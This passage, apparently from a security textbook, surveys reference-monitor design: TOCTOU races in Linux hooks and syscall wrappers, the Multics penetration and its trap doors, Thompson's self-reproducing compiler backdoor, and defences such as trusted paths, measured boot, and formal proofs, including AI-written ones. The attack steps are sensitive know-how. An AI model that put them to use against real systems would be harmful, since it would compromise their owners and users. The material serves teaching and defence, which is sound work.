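Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang (2002), in *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework*, point out that complete mediation is harder to verify with hooks placed inside the kernel than with checks at its entrance. They built tools that analyze the kernel as it runs. Such tools can find missing hooks only on the paths that the test programs use.

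The same researchers also tried static analysis, which examines code without running it. In *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement*, Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger (2002) used a tool that lets analysts add labels to a program's data types. They labeled each protected object "unchecked", and passing a hook changed the label to "checked". Functions that performed sensitive operations accepted only checked objects. The tool reported every place where an unchecked object might reach such a function.

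This let them verify complete mediation for operations on important kernel data structures. It also turned up several potential vulnerabilities, one of which they showed was exploitable. It involved locking a file:

1. A program asks the kernel to lock a file, which it identifies by a number.
2. The kernel looks up the file with that number, and the hook approves it.
3. The kernel passes the number, rather than the file it found, to the routine that sets the lock.
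4. That routine looks up the number again. If another thread of the program has meanwhile given the number to a different file, the kernel locks a file that no hook has approved.

This kind of analysis shows that some check comes before each operation, but it may be the wrong check. For example, a hook that tested for read permission before a write would pass the analysis. Zhang and colleagues found that CQUAL could detect this error too, but only if someone first lists the authorization each operation needs. The tool can also miss errors if analysts leave out some of the labels.

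Researchers were still working on the problem twenty years later, when the Linux kernel had millions of lines of code and hundreds of permission checks. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2022) present another static analysis tool in *Automatic Permission Check Analysis for Linux Kernel*.

### Permissions that outlast their withdrawal

Even when every access passes a check, the check may rely on an old decision. This can happen in a system that checks permission only when a program opens a file:

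1. At 9:00 an analyst's program opens a file for reading. The system consults the access control list and gives the program a handle, which records that reading is allowed.
2. At 9:05 the file's owner removes the analyst from the list.
3. At 9:10 the program reads the file through the handle. The system consults only the handle, so the read succeeds.

Saltzer's principle for the designers of Multics was that a system should check every access for *current* authority. He added that if the system remembers decisions, its designers have to consider how changes will reach the remembered copies. Multics descriptors are such copies, so the supervisor keeps pointers from each segment to every descriptor derived from its access control list. When someone changes the list, the supervisor follows the pointers and updates the descriptors immediately, so a process's next reference fails if the new list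 forbids it. Saltzer's early draft, *Protection in Multics*, lists this immediate withdrawal of access among the system's new ideas.

SCOMP's protection module keeps copies of recently used descriptors for speed. A program that changes a descriptor in memory must also invalidate the module's copy, or the old permission stays in force. Permissions for premapped transfers are harder to withdraw, because the module must not change the descriptor until the device has finished. An administrator who withdraws a permission during the transfer has to wait for it to end or find a way to stop the device.

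### Arguments that change after the check

The file-locking flaw in Linux is a time-of-check-to-time-of-use race. *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (Watson, 2007) studied such races in system-call wrappers, which intercept a program's requests at the entrance to the kernel. Developers of research systems and antivirus products liked wrappers because wrappers let them add security rules without modifying the kernel.

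System call wrappers resemble reference monitors in that they run in the kernel's protected memory and every system call passes through them. They also avoid complex changes to the kernel. But many system calls take a pointer to data in the program's own memory. The wrapper copies the data to check it, and the kernel later makes its own copy to use. A second process or thread can change the data between the two copies, so the kernel may use data the wrapper never checked.

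Watson used this against Sysjail, a wrapper that confined programs to certain network addresses:

1. The first process puts a permitted address in memory that it shares with a second process. It then calls bind, the request to use a network address.
2. Sysjail copies the address and approves it.
3. The second process, running on another processor, replaces the address with a forbidden one.
4. The kernel copies the forbidden address and binds the program to it.

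With one set of wrappers, the gap between the two copies was often only 5,000 to 15,000 processor cycles, or less than 5 millionths of a second on Watson's 3.2 GHz machine, but the attacks succeeded every time. On a machine with one processor, an attacker can widen the gap by arranging for part of the data to be on disk. The kernel then has to wait for the disk, which gives the second process millions of cycles to act.

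Sixteen of the 23 UNIX wrappers in that set had at least one such flaw. Some of the flaws affected audit trails. Watson also attacked a prerelease version of Sudo, a tool that lets users run approved commands with another user's rights. He changed a command's text between logging and execution, so the log showed a different command from the one that ran.

One proposed remedy is to make the relevant memory read-only during the call. This can break legitimate programs that keep other data in the same memory page, and Watson found vulnerabilities in a system that used this approach. Another remedy is to copy the data once and have both the wrapper and the kernel use that copy, which slows every call. Copying stops an attacker from changing a file name after the check, but not from making the same name refer to a different file.

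The sounder solution is to put the check inside the kernel, next to the operation, and to lock the object so that nothing can change it in between. Some security frameworks do this, including one for FreeBSD, another open-source operating system. This requires changing the kernel, which wrappers were meant to avoid. Even a check inside the kernel can still fail if something changes between check and use, as the file-locking flaw showed.

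Multics had dealt with a similar danger in input and output. A hardware channel carries out a transfer by following a small program. Some systems let users write these channel programs and even change them during the transfer, and Saltzer thought it quite hard to protect other users against that without restricting the programs or making the user wait. The Multics supervisor instead wrote the channel programs and kept them where users couldn't reach them. Incoming data went into a protected buffer, and the user got it only after the supervisor had had a chance to check it.

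### Tracing every path

An evaluator can test a claim of complete mediation by working from the objects toward the checks, since starting from the checks would only confirm that the known ones exist.

1. List the objects. These include files, memory and devices, but also the permission lists and descriptors themselves, and any shared table that could serve as a covert channel.
2. For each object, list the operations, including creating it, deleting it and changing its permissions.
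3. For each operation, list every path by which it can happen. Besides ordinary instructions and system calls, look for device transfers, services that act on a user's behalf, debugging tools and start-up code.
4. For each path, identify the exact hardware or line of code that makes the check. Establish whose permissions it uses, whether the operation uses the same data that the check examined, and how soon a withdrawn permission takes effect.
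5. Try to get around each check, and repeat the exercise when someone changes the system.

Landwehr and colleagues describe SCOMP's hardware in enough detail to fill in part of such a list. The object here is a block of memory.

| Path | Where the check occurs | What the evaluator still has to examine |
|---|---|---|
| A program reads or writes the block | In the protection module, on every reference | Whether software invalidates old copies of descriptors |
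| A device uses a mapped transfer | In the module, on every reference | Whether the module uses the permissions of the process that started the transfer |
| A device uses a premapped transfer | In the module, once, before the transfer | Whether the device stays within its range |
| A privileged routine uses an address from its caller | In the module, but at the caller's privilege only if the routine first issues a special instruction | Whether every routine issues it each time |
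| Start-up code runs from read-only memory | Nowhere, because the module isn't yet checking | All of that code |

The fourth row shows a difference from Multics, which automatically checks an address at the caller's level of privilege. SCOMP can make the same check, but only if the programmer asks for it. An evaluator of SCOMP therefore has to read every privileged routine that accepts an address. By Anderson's reasoning about exemptions, someone must verify those routines, the premapped devices and the start-up code.

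## Protecting the monitor from tampering

An attacker who can't bypass a monitor can try to change it instead. The code that makes the check is the obvious target, but there are others.

| Target | Example of tampering |
|---|---|
| Code | Adding a hidden command that skips the check |
| Authorization tables | Changing a file's access control list, or the identity attached to a process |
| Configuration | Turning off auditing or a defense against covert channels |
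| Command channel | Altering an administrator's command on its way to the monitor |

Ordinary users attack these targets through the programs they run. Administrators can misuse their legitimate powers over the monitor. Suppliers can tamper with the code as they write it. Anderson reported that the Air Force was reluctant to certify commercial systems partly because outsiders had developed the operating systems. One of those outsiders could install a trap door, hidden code that gives access to anyone who knows how to trigger it. An accomplice with an ordinary account could later trigger it by typing a particular string of characters. Hiring only cleared programmers to write the Air Force's own applications wouldn't help if the trap door was in the operating system.

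### Rings and execution domains

The main defense against ordinary users is to keep the monitor where their programs can't change it. The Orange Book requires the trusted computing base (TCB) to have its own execution domain. A domain is the set of things a program can access while it runs. The monitor's code and tables belong in its own domain, and no user program may have the right to change them.

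In Multics, the monitor runs in ring 0 and controls the descriptor tables, the access control lists and the record of each process's user. User programs normally run in ring 4. They can request a change, for instance to an access control list, but the code behind the gate into ring 0 first checks whether the user may make it.

Because the rings are nested, code in ring 0 has no protection from other code in ring 0. The VAX security kernel has the same weakness. It runs in its own domain beneath the guest operating systems, but its nearly 49,000 executable statements all share one processor mode. Karger and colleagues divided the kernel into layers and forbade lower layers from calling higher ones, but enforced this rule by inspecting the code. Each layer also checks what it receives from the layers above and crashes the system if something looks wrong.

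### The Multics evaluation

In the early 1970s the Air Force Data Services Center in the Pentagon wanted to serve users with Secret and Top Secret clearances on one Multics system. Two Air Force officers, Karger and Schell, tested whether this would be safe and reported their results in *Multics Security Evaluation* (1974). They tested the Honeywell 645, the first Multics machine, which handled rings in software. They spent less than half of one person's time on the work and looked for only one weakness in each of three areas: hardware, software and operating procedures. They developed their attacks on a machine at the Rome Air Development Center, then used them on MIT's machine while trying to avoid detection, as a foreign agent would.

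A program tested the hardware by trying a forbidden or sensitive operation once a minute. It ran for 1,100 hours over a year and detected no component failure that affected security, but it found a design error that made the processor skip the access check for one particular arrangement of instructions. Honeywell's engineers had introduced the error in a modification to MIT's machine and then made the same modification everywhere else.

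They found three weaknesses in the software:

- **A privileged routine in the user's ring.** The routine that reported errors to user programs had to run in master mode, in which the hardware did not check access. Such routines belonged in ring 0, but entering ring 0 was slow, so the designers moved this one out. Its safeguards were meant for accidental errors by other supervisor code, and a malicious caller could use it to run instructions in master mode.
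- **An unfinished audit.** Some ring 0 code relied on a register that users couldn't change. The designers later unlocked the register and began looking for all the code that depended on the lock, but never finished. Karger and Schell guessed that they had missed something, and found that they had.
- **A pointer that changed when followed.** Ring 0 code checked an address supplied by a user, then followed the same pointer again and reached a different address. This is the same kind of flaw that Watson later exploited in system-call wrappers, though here the attacker didn't need a second process.

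Once Karger and Schell could write to protected memory, they changed the identity attached to their own process. Multics stored this identity twice, once for printing messages and once for checking against access control lists. They changed only the second copy. The system then gave them another user's access while its list of logged-in users still showed their real names. They also reset files' last-modified dates, using a routine meant for restoring backups.

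The penetration team conservatively estimated that the penetrations took 257 hours of work and $1,560 of computer time. The work required the skills of a recent computer science graduate with nine months of Multics programming experience.

The flaws Karger and Schell exploited in Multics were mostly shortcuts and oversights in implementing the design. The ring hardware in the next Multics machine, the Honeywell 6180, removed the flaws they had used on the 645. But they found new ones in a brief look at the 6180, and finding and exploiting one of them took less than five hours. They still thought Multics was better than other commercial systems. They judged it acceptable for the Pentagon only if every user had at least a Secret clearance and the Air Force would assume that none of them was malicious. For anything more open, they wanted a version rebuilt around a security kernel.

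### Code altered before it is loaded

Rings protect code only after the system has loaded it. If someone alters the code before then, the hardware protects the altered version just as well.

Karger and Schell added a trap door to the compiled code of a ring 0 routine on MIT's 645. Anyone who supplied the right 72-bit key could use it to read or write any word that ring 0 could reach. They altered the library copies of the routine and reset the dates on them, which the maintenance staff checked regularly. The staff would then install the trap door for them by copying it from the library when they made the next system tape. The exercise took about 18 hours and $80 of computer time.

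Karger and Schell recount in *Thirty Years Later* (2002) that they put a disarmed trap door into the software for the Honeywell 6180, and that Honeywell delivered it to the Pentagon with the rest of the system. Changing one instruction would have made it dangerous. Their 1974 report hinted at its existence, but nobody found it until about a year after publication, when it returned an unexpected error during a security audit at General Motors. An attacker without access to the development machine could, for example, have intercepted an update in the mail or sent a false one on forged stationery.

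A trap door in compiled code doesn't appear in the source code, so a careful customer might review the source and recompile everything. The Pentagon's contract required Honeywell to supply source code for this purpose. But Karger and Schell pointed out that a compiler with its own trap door could add hidden code whenever it compiled part of the supervisor. The compiler was written in PL/I, the language it compiled, so it could also recognize its own source and copy the trap door into its next version. They estimated that this attack would cost perhaps five times as much as their others.

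Ken Thompson, one of the creators of UNIX, read about the idea in the Air Force report and tried it. In a lecture accepting the Turing Award, Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, explained the principle:

1. He changed the source of the C compiler so that it would recognize the UNIX login program and make it accept an extra password that he knew. A second change made the compiler recognize its own source and insert both changes again.
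2. He compiled this source and installed the result as the official compiler.
3. He removed both changes from the source. The installed compiler would put them back whenever anyone used it to compile the clean version.

Thompson concluded that you can't trust code you did not totally create yourself, however carefully you check the source. He added that he could equally have hidden the change in an assembler or the processor's microcode, and that such changes are harder to detect at lower levels.

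Taken literally, this conclusion rules out almost all use of computers. Wheeler replies in *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that everyone has to rely on other people's work, and that the real problem was the lack of a practical way to check it independently. Wheeler developed such a check from a suggestion by Henry Spencer and formally proved it in a dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009).

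In the simplest case, a compiler A has supposedly compiled itself from source code S. The defender obtains a second compiler, T, that can also compile S. Let C(S) be the program that a compiler C produces from S.

1. Compile S with T, which gives a new compiler X = T(S).
2. Compile S again with X, which gives Y = X(S).
3. Compare Y with A, bit for bit.

X will usually differ from A because T and A translate the same source into different instructions. But if T translates correctly, X behaves as S specifies. If A also behaves as S specifies, X and A must produce the same output when they compile S. X produces Y and A reproduces itself, so Y and A should be identical. If A contains a trap door that isn't in S, Y will lack it and won't match A. If a different "parent" compiler built A, step 1 uses the parent's source instead.

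The test requires the parent compiler to give the same output every time it compiles the same source. T may contain trap doors, as long as none of them affects this test. An attacker would therefore have to corrupt both A and T to escape detection, and the defender can choose T after the attack. Wheeler applied the method to four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted one and GCC, which is large and widely used.

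A match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source, so somebody still has to read the source. In 2016, programmers discovered that when a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio compiled a program, it quietly added calls that reported usage data. Wheeler notes that his test typically wouldn't detect such additions. Comparing two chips is also much harder than comparing two files. Researchers at the University of Michigan demonstrated a sabotaged processor in 2016. The kind of alteration they used can be as small as one logic gate, and a single employee at a chip factory could make it.

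Digital's developers worked on the VAX kernel on a machine in a locked room, off the company network, and reviewed every change. They planned to ship the program that verified the kernel separately from the kernel itself, so that nobody could corrupt both by intercepting one delivery. But they compiled the kernel with Digital's standard compilers. If a compiler had put a trap door in the kernel, the delivered copy would still have passed verification, because Digital's own copy would have had the same trap door.

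### Confirming an administrator's command

An intact monitor can still do harm if it executes a forged command. Administrators of the VAX kernel normally typed their commands in VMS or ULTRIX, the guest operating systems, because a convenient command line takes a lot of code, which the developers wanted to keep out of the kernel. But this meant that an untrusted system handled each command before the kernel received it.

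For sensitive commands, the kernel therefore asked for confirmation over a trusted path, which is a direct connection between the user and the TCB that other software can't interfere with. Suppose a manager wants to delete a kernel file called STATUS.RPT:

1. The manager types the command in VMS, which passes it to the kernel and asks the manager to press the Secure Attention Key. On these terminals it was the BREAK key.
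2. The key connects the terminal to the kernel. No guest program can intercept the keypress or fake one.
3. The kernel displays the action it is about to take and asks the manager to approve or reject it.
4. The manager approves. The kernel deletes the file and returns the terminal to VMS.

If a Trojan horse in VMS changes the file name from STATUS.RPT to PAYROLL.DAT before passing on the manager's command, the kernel displays PAYROLL.DAT, and the manager can reject the deletion. A keypress without this display would confirm that a person was present, but not which command that person intended. The Trojan horse also can't complete a command of its own, because it can't press the key. This protection works only if the manager reads the display and presses the key before trusting any screen that looks like the kernel's.

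The kernel applied the same idea to documents. A user who wanted to lower a file's secrecy class normally had to inspect the contents first, in case a Trojan horse had added something. The kernel rejected files with invisible control characters. It also rejected lines that ended in a space, since a program could use those spaces to encode information that the reader wouldn't see.

### Dividing administrators' powers

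A trusted path shows that an administrator meant to give a command, but the administrator may be dishonest. The VAX kernel divided administrative power into 15 user privileges, which people could exercise only through the trusted path. These are some of them:

| Privilege | What the holder can do |
|---|---|
| OPERATE | Start and shut down the system, mount disks, change printer paper |
| REGISTER | Register users, virtual machines and devices, and change their non-security attributes |
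| CLASSIFY_SUBJECT | Assign access classes and privileges |
| SET_PASSWORD | Change users' passwords and the rules for passwords |
| DOWNGRADE_SECRECY | Lower the secrecy class of text after inspecting it |
| SET_AUDIT | Control the audit log and real-time alarms |
| DELETE_AUDIT | Delete audit data |

A site can give these privileges to different people. If one person holds REGISTER and another holds CLASSIFY_SUBJECT, both must act to create a new user with access to Secret files. CLASSIFY_SUBJECT needs to be watched most closely because its holder assigns the other privileges.

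The two audit privileges also work best apart. A person who has only SET_AUDIT can stop the system from recording future events but can't erase what it has already recorded. A person with only DELETE_AUDIT can clear old records to free disk space but can't switch off recording. (A dishonest holder of DELETE_AUDIT could still destroy evidence, so the records themselves need protection too.)

Of the administrators' privileges, only the downgrading ones override the access rules, and the kernel audits their use. An operator with a Secret clearance still can't open a Top Secret file. The site can restrict which privileges work from which terminal, for example by allowing OPERATE only in the machine room.

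### Measured boot and remote attestation

Before installing the VAX kernel, a site had to run a separate program that computed cryptographic checksums of the machine's microcode and console software. If anyone later ran an untrusted operating system on the machine, or even a hardware diagnostic, the site had to reinstall the microcode and console software. Many current computers make a similar check every time they start, using a security chip such as a Trusted Platform Module.

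In measured boot, each piece of start-up software computes a hash of the next piece and sends it to the chip before running that piece. The chip combines each new measurement m with the value already in a register R:

R_new = H(R_old ∥ m)

Here H is a cryptographic hash function and ∥ joins two strings. Software can add measurements to the register but can't set it to a value of its choice. An altered operating system therefore can't remove its own measurement, which the chip received before that system began to run. Measured boot still lets the altered system start. Preventing that requires a separate mechanism, secure boot, which refuses to run software without an approved signature.

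Remote attestation lets another computer examine the result:

1. The remote computer sends a new random number.
2. The chip signs this number and the register's value with a key that software can't extract.
3. The machine returns the signature and a list of its measurements.
4. The remote computer checks the signature, recomputes the register's value from the list, and compares each measurement with those of software it accepts.

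The random number stops the machine from reusing an old answer. If everything matches, the remote party learns that a genuine chip has received exactly these measurements since the machine last started. If the first start-up code was trustworthy, which no measurement can establish, the remote party also knows what software the machine loaded.

The remote party doesn't learn whether that software is safe. The trap door that Honeywell delivered to the Pentagon would have passed the check, because the manufacturer's own copy contained it. The remote party also doesn't learn what has happened in memory since start-up, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in the running monitor can alter it without changing the register. Unless the start-up software also measures the permission lists, a machine could pass with the right monitor and a list that gives everyone access to everything.

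## Making the monitor small enough to verify

Attestation does not show that the monitor itself is correct. Anderson's third requirement, that the mechanism be small enough to analyze and test completely, addresses this. Meeting that requirement was far out of reach in 1972, when the operating systems Anderson described had more than 100,000 instructions and researchers could prove the correctness of programs only a few hundred lines long.

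Testing can't cover every input, even for a small routine. A routine that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and a computer trying a billion of them every second would need about 585 years. A proof covers all the inputs at once, but longer code takes more work to prove. For decades, designers therefore concentrated on making the monitor smaller and simpler. AI models have recently greatly reduced the work of writing proofs.

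### From a policy to running code

A proof that a system is secure has to connect several descriptions of it:

1. The policy model states the rules, such as Bell and LaPadula's.
2. The top-level specification lists the operations that programs can request from the trusted computing base (TCB), with their effects and error messages.
3. The source code carries out those operations.
4. The compiled code is what the hardware runs.

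Each description has to agree with the one before it. Checking a specification against a model is easiest to see in a small case. Suppose the system keeps a set b of pairs (s, o), each meaning that subject s has file o open for reading. The model requires that

for every (s, o) in b, class(s) dominates class(o).

The verifier first shows that the rule holds when the system starts, because b is empty then. The verifier then shows that no operation can take the system from a state that obeys the rule to one that breaks it. Opening a file is safe if the specification adds a pair only after comparing the classes. Closing a file removes a pair, so it can't break the rule.

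But suppose an administrator can raise a file's class from Secret to Top Secret. If a Secret user has the file open, the rule holds before the change and fails after it, so the proof fails at this operation. The designer can repair the specification by making the system close the file for that user first. A tester would find the flaw only by opening the file as a Secret user and then raising its class.

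The Orange Book asked for more of this chain in each of its upper classes.

| Evidence | B2 | B3 | A1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy model | Formal, with a proof that it is consistent | As B2 | As B2 |
| Top-level specification | Descriptive | Descriptive | Descriptive and formal |
| Specification agrees with model | No separate argument | Convincing argument | Formal proof where tools allow, informal argument elsewhere |
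| Code agrees with specification | Testing | Informal demonstration and testing | Informal demonstration and testing, with each part of the formal specification matched to code |
| Structure of the TCB | Largely independent modules | Layers, with code irrelevant to protection removed | As B3 |

A1 thus left the link between specification and source code unproved. Developers could prove that the specified operation for opening a file compares the two classes, but a programmer could still write the comparison the wrong way round in the code. Only reading and testing the code would catch the mistake. The Orange Book accurately calls A1 "verified design" and leaves proofs of source code to a possible class beyond it. A1 also didn't require a proof that the compiler, where Thompson hid his trap door, had translated the source correctly.

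### The VAX kernel's layers

Digital's developers tried to meet these requirements in a full-sized system, the VAX security kernel. They specified it in a formal language called Ina Jo, and Karger and colleagues reported in 1990 that proofs about the specification were in progress. The kernel had 48,785 executable statements. Since one statement usually compiles into several instructions, it may have been no smaller than the operating systems that Anderson thought too large to analyze. To make it verifiable, the developers had to rely on its structure as well as its size.

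The rule that lower layers could never call higher ones let reviewers work from the bottom up. A reviewer studying one layer could assume that the layers below it met their specifications, and could ignore the layers above. If calls had gone both ways, the reviewer might have had to understand the whole kernel before being sure of any part.

Such an order takes some effort to design. A memory manager needs the scheduler so that other work can continue while it waits for the disk, but the scheduler needs the memory manager to store its records. The VAX developers removed this circular dependency by splitting the scheduler in two. The lower part handled basic processes and did not depend on the memory-management layers, which were built on top of it. The upper part scheduled the virtual machines and used the memory-management layers.

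The audit trail layer had 543 statements, about 1 percent of the kernel. A reviewer could read all of it closely, though its correctness still depended on the layers beneath. The kernel also checked calls between layers and crashed if something looked wrong. A crash is bad for users but better than a leak, so these checks gave some protection against mistakes that reviewers missed.

The developers also left out some features. Many virtual machine monitors can run inside one of their own virtual machines, which helps people developing the monitors. Digital designed its processor changes to allow this, but didn't write the kernel software for it, because that software would have made the TCB more complex and done little for customers. The developers also omitted a facility for debugging one virtual machine from another. Users could log in to the kernel, but only to run its verified code, and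 had to run their own programs inside a virtual machine.

VMS ran at under half its normal speed on the kernel but was still fast enough for daily work. All of the kernel's development moved onto virtual machines on a VAX 8800, where about 40 engineers and managers were logged in on a typical day, editing, compiling and building the system. Karger and colleagues believed that no earlier security kernel had supported its own development team.

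### Why Digital withdrew it

Digital canceled the product in 1990, after a successful field test with customers. The company had begun planning security improvements for the VAX in mid-1979, and the A1 evaluation was still in its design analysis phase at the time of the cancellation. By then customers were moving from large shared computers to networked workstations, and the kernel did not support Ethernet, the usual way of connecting them.

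Hardware changes were another burden. The kernel depended on modified microcode, and it ran on the VAX 8810 but not on the 8820, 8830 or 8840, which had different microcode and consoles. Digital would have had to keep adapting the kernel to new models, and any change to a verified system means repeating some of the review.

Few customers would have paid for this. Karger and colleagues mention a "limited market" for A1 systems as one reason Digital had rejected its earlier plan for a VMS emulator, which they also expected to face export controls. Both problems also applied to the finished kernel. Digital had put many of its security improvements into ordinary VMS, so customers who wanted some extra protection could get it without losing half their machine's speed.

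Other security kernels of the period had narrower uses.

| System | Size and setting | Rating | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| KSOS | A kernel with a UNIX-like interface for the PDP-11 minicomputer | None, since it came before the Orange Book | Mainly experimental systems, including guards |
| SCOMP | About 10,000 lines of kernel code, mostly Pascal, on a minicomputer with added protection hardware | A1 in 1984 | Guards that pass messages between networks |
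| GEMSOS | A compact kernel for Intel processors | A1 in 1994, as a network component | Military network encryption and other special-purpose systems |

KSOS was designed as a general replacement for UNIX and was too slow to succeed. SCOMP and GEMSOS lasted longer because they mostly did one job for customers who had no good substitute. A guard doesn't need to run existing applications such as spreadsheets, and its owner may accept an old processor if there is a good argument that Secret files won't leak.

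### seL4 and the missing link

In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a proof of the link that A1 had left open, showing that the C code of seL4, a microkernel, agrees with its specification. A microkernel does only the most basic work in the processor's privileged mode, such as separating programs' memory and passing messages between them. Device drivers and file systems run outside it as ordinary programs. In seL4, a program needs a capability for almost everything it does. A capability is an unforgeable token that identifies an object and the operations allowed on it.

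The main theorem is a refinement. For any sequence of requests i, let A(i) be the set of behaviors that the specification allows and C(i) the set that the code can produce. The researchers proved that

C(i) ⊆ A(i) for every i.

To do this, they defined when a state of the running code corresponds to a state in the specification. They then showed that each step of the code matches one or more steps that the specification allows and ends in a corresponding state. The specification contains no step in which the kernel crashes or writes past the end of an array, so the code can't do these things either.

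Later proofs connected the specification to security policies. One showed that a program can change only what its capabilities permit. Another showed that a properly configured system prevents unauthorized information flow, though it didn't cover timing channels. Researchers also proved that, for one family of processors, the compiled code agrees with the C code, which removed the need to trust the compiler there.

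*AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives the usual figures for this work as 8,700 lines of C, 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years. About nine of those person-years went into tools and methods that later projects could reuse. The effort also found 144 bugs in the C code, after testing had found only 16.

A proof of the VAX kernel's code would have taken about 110 person-years at seL4's rate, counting each statement as a line of C. This crude estimate suggests why nobody demanded such a proof in 1983.

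The 2009 proof still assumed that the compiler, start-up code, several hundred lines of assembly language, cache handling, and hardware were correct. Devices that write directly to memory could also break the guarantees unless something else restrained them. The proof also doesn't protect a system whose builder gives a hostile program the wrong capability, because the kernel will allow whatever access that capability grants.

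Formal verification has had some success against real attackers. Brookings' *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity* describes how DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, loaded formally verified software into a helicopter's flight control computer and invited expert hackers to attack it. The hackers repeatedly tried and failed to gain unauthorized control. The wider program also used seL4.

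### Proofs written by AI

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a company that develops AI for verifying programs. Anthropic's language model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing (running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it fails).

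The proofs cover only part of what these libraries do. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they cover 239 entry points, the places where the fuzzing tests call the libraries. For each one, Claude proved that on every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a condition the programmer wrote into the code to be checked as it runs). РБК-Україна's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ*, a Ukrainian news report, adds that the programs run a single thread and contain all the library code they need, and that the environment is a mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V processor.

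The work on each test went roughly as follows:

1. Claude turned the existing fuzzing test into a formal specification.
2. It tried to prove that the compiled program met the specification for all permitted inputs.
3. A separate program called Rocq checked the proof.
4. If a bug made the proof impossible, Claude corrected the code and proved the new version.

This turned up hundreds of bugs that years of fuzzing had missed. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of almost 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory. A proof has to cover that combination, which a fuzzer is unlikely to try.

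OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total length of these proofs at about 180 million lines, with around 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines of proof per machine instruction. seL4 needed 23 lines of proof per line of C, and Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives a ratio of 8 for CompCert, a verified C compiler. One instruction usually does less than one line of C, so Claude's proofs are much longer relative to the work the program does, but they cost less to produce because people don't have to write them.

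People don't have to read the proofs that a language model writes. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if the model writes nonsense, because the proof checker will reject it and the model can try again. The checker is a small program, so experts can examine it thoroughly. This follows Anderson's idea of using a small trusted mechanism to control the output of a large untrusted one.

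Mathematicians now rely on the same arrangement. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found with Claude in November 2026. The proof is about 17 million lines long and is written for Lean, another proof checker. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written its core in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in every version.

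### What the proofs leave out

A reference monitor that approved every request would exit normally on every input, so it could pass Anthropic's test and still be useless. To verify a monitor, someone must also specify which requests it should refuse.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports on logic bugs, in which software breaks one of its own rules, often without crashing. Anthropic's researchers found one in Caliptra, which serves as a chip's root of trust. The bug could have let the chip run unverified firmware, undermining any measurements that began there. They found another in the part of Linux that checks small programs, in a format called eBPF, before the kernel runs them.

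The same work shows how much a specification helps, because the hard part in many of these cases was knowing what the code was supposed to do. Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos 5 the source code of programs with 21 known logic bugs. When the model had to work out which rules the code should obey, it found 8 of the bugs by writing informal correctness proofs and 11 by reviewing the code. When the researchers supplied the rules, it found all 21 by writing proofs and 20 by reviewing the code.

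Metz makes a similar point in *Cyber Defence* about startups trying to verify software with AI. An AI system can write a proof only after someone has specified how the program should behave, and designers can't foresee everything that will go wrong in use. For some programs, though, a good specification already exists. Anthropic also used Claude to prove that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, follows the published standard, which is a much stronger result than showing that it doesn't crash.

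Software beneath the verified program can also fail. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes fuzzed a version of zlib verified in Lean. According to the results quoted by jmason (2026) in a post of the same title, 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the verified code. But there were two bugs outside the part the proofs covered, including a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses.

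One remedy is to verify the entire compiled program. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux program for x86 processors, including the standard C library. The proof starts from the compiler's output, so it doesn't depend on the compiler. It does depend on the model of the processor, and x86 is harder to model than RISC-V.

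Another approach is to concentrate on code directly exposed to attackers. Android's Binder driver runs in the kernel of about three billion devices and interprets messages from applications. Runtime Verification, a company that sells formal verification, proved that the code that interprets these messages never panics (stops with a fatal error), whatever an application sends. A monitor similarly reads requests that hostile programs may have written.

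### How far cheaper proof answers the critics

Marvin Schaefer, who helped write the Orange Book, was among those who later argued that high assurance cost too much and arrived too late. The VAX kernel is an example of both problems. Digital spent about a decade on it, and by the end customers were ceasing to buy the kind of computer it was designed to share securely. Such systems were expensive and slow to build, even if that may not be why the market failed. Defenders can reply that GEMSOS and SCOMP found uses, and that the government asked for A1 systems without buying enough of them to support an industry.

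AI has reduced the work of writing proofs. Theorem reports that AI translated 1,276 statements from a logic textbook between two proof languages, with verification, for about two person-days of human effort. It estimates that people would have needed 2.75 person-years, roughly 350 times as much. A kernel is harder than a textbook because its parts share memory and interrupt one another, so the reduction there may be smaller. Even a 35-fold reduction would cut seL4's 20 person-years to about seven person-months.

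Making proofs easier to produce should also reduce delays, since a verified system needs new proofs whenever it changes. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes a small case from AdaCore, which makes verification tools. Code that Ochem had proved correct seven years earlier no longer passed verification, although it hadn't changed, because the newer proving software searched for proofs differently. Repairing the proofs would have taken several days of routine work, so Ochem put it off for years before giving it to an AI agent.

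But cheap proofs wouldn't have saved the VAX kernel. A1 didn't require a proof of the code, so Digital had never planned to pay for one. The kernel's troubles came from drivers, microcode, a slow evaluation and a lack of buyers, and cheap proofs would have helped only a little with any of those. AI can also write drivers, but that saving is separate from the saving on proofs.

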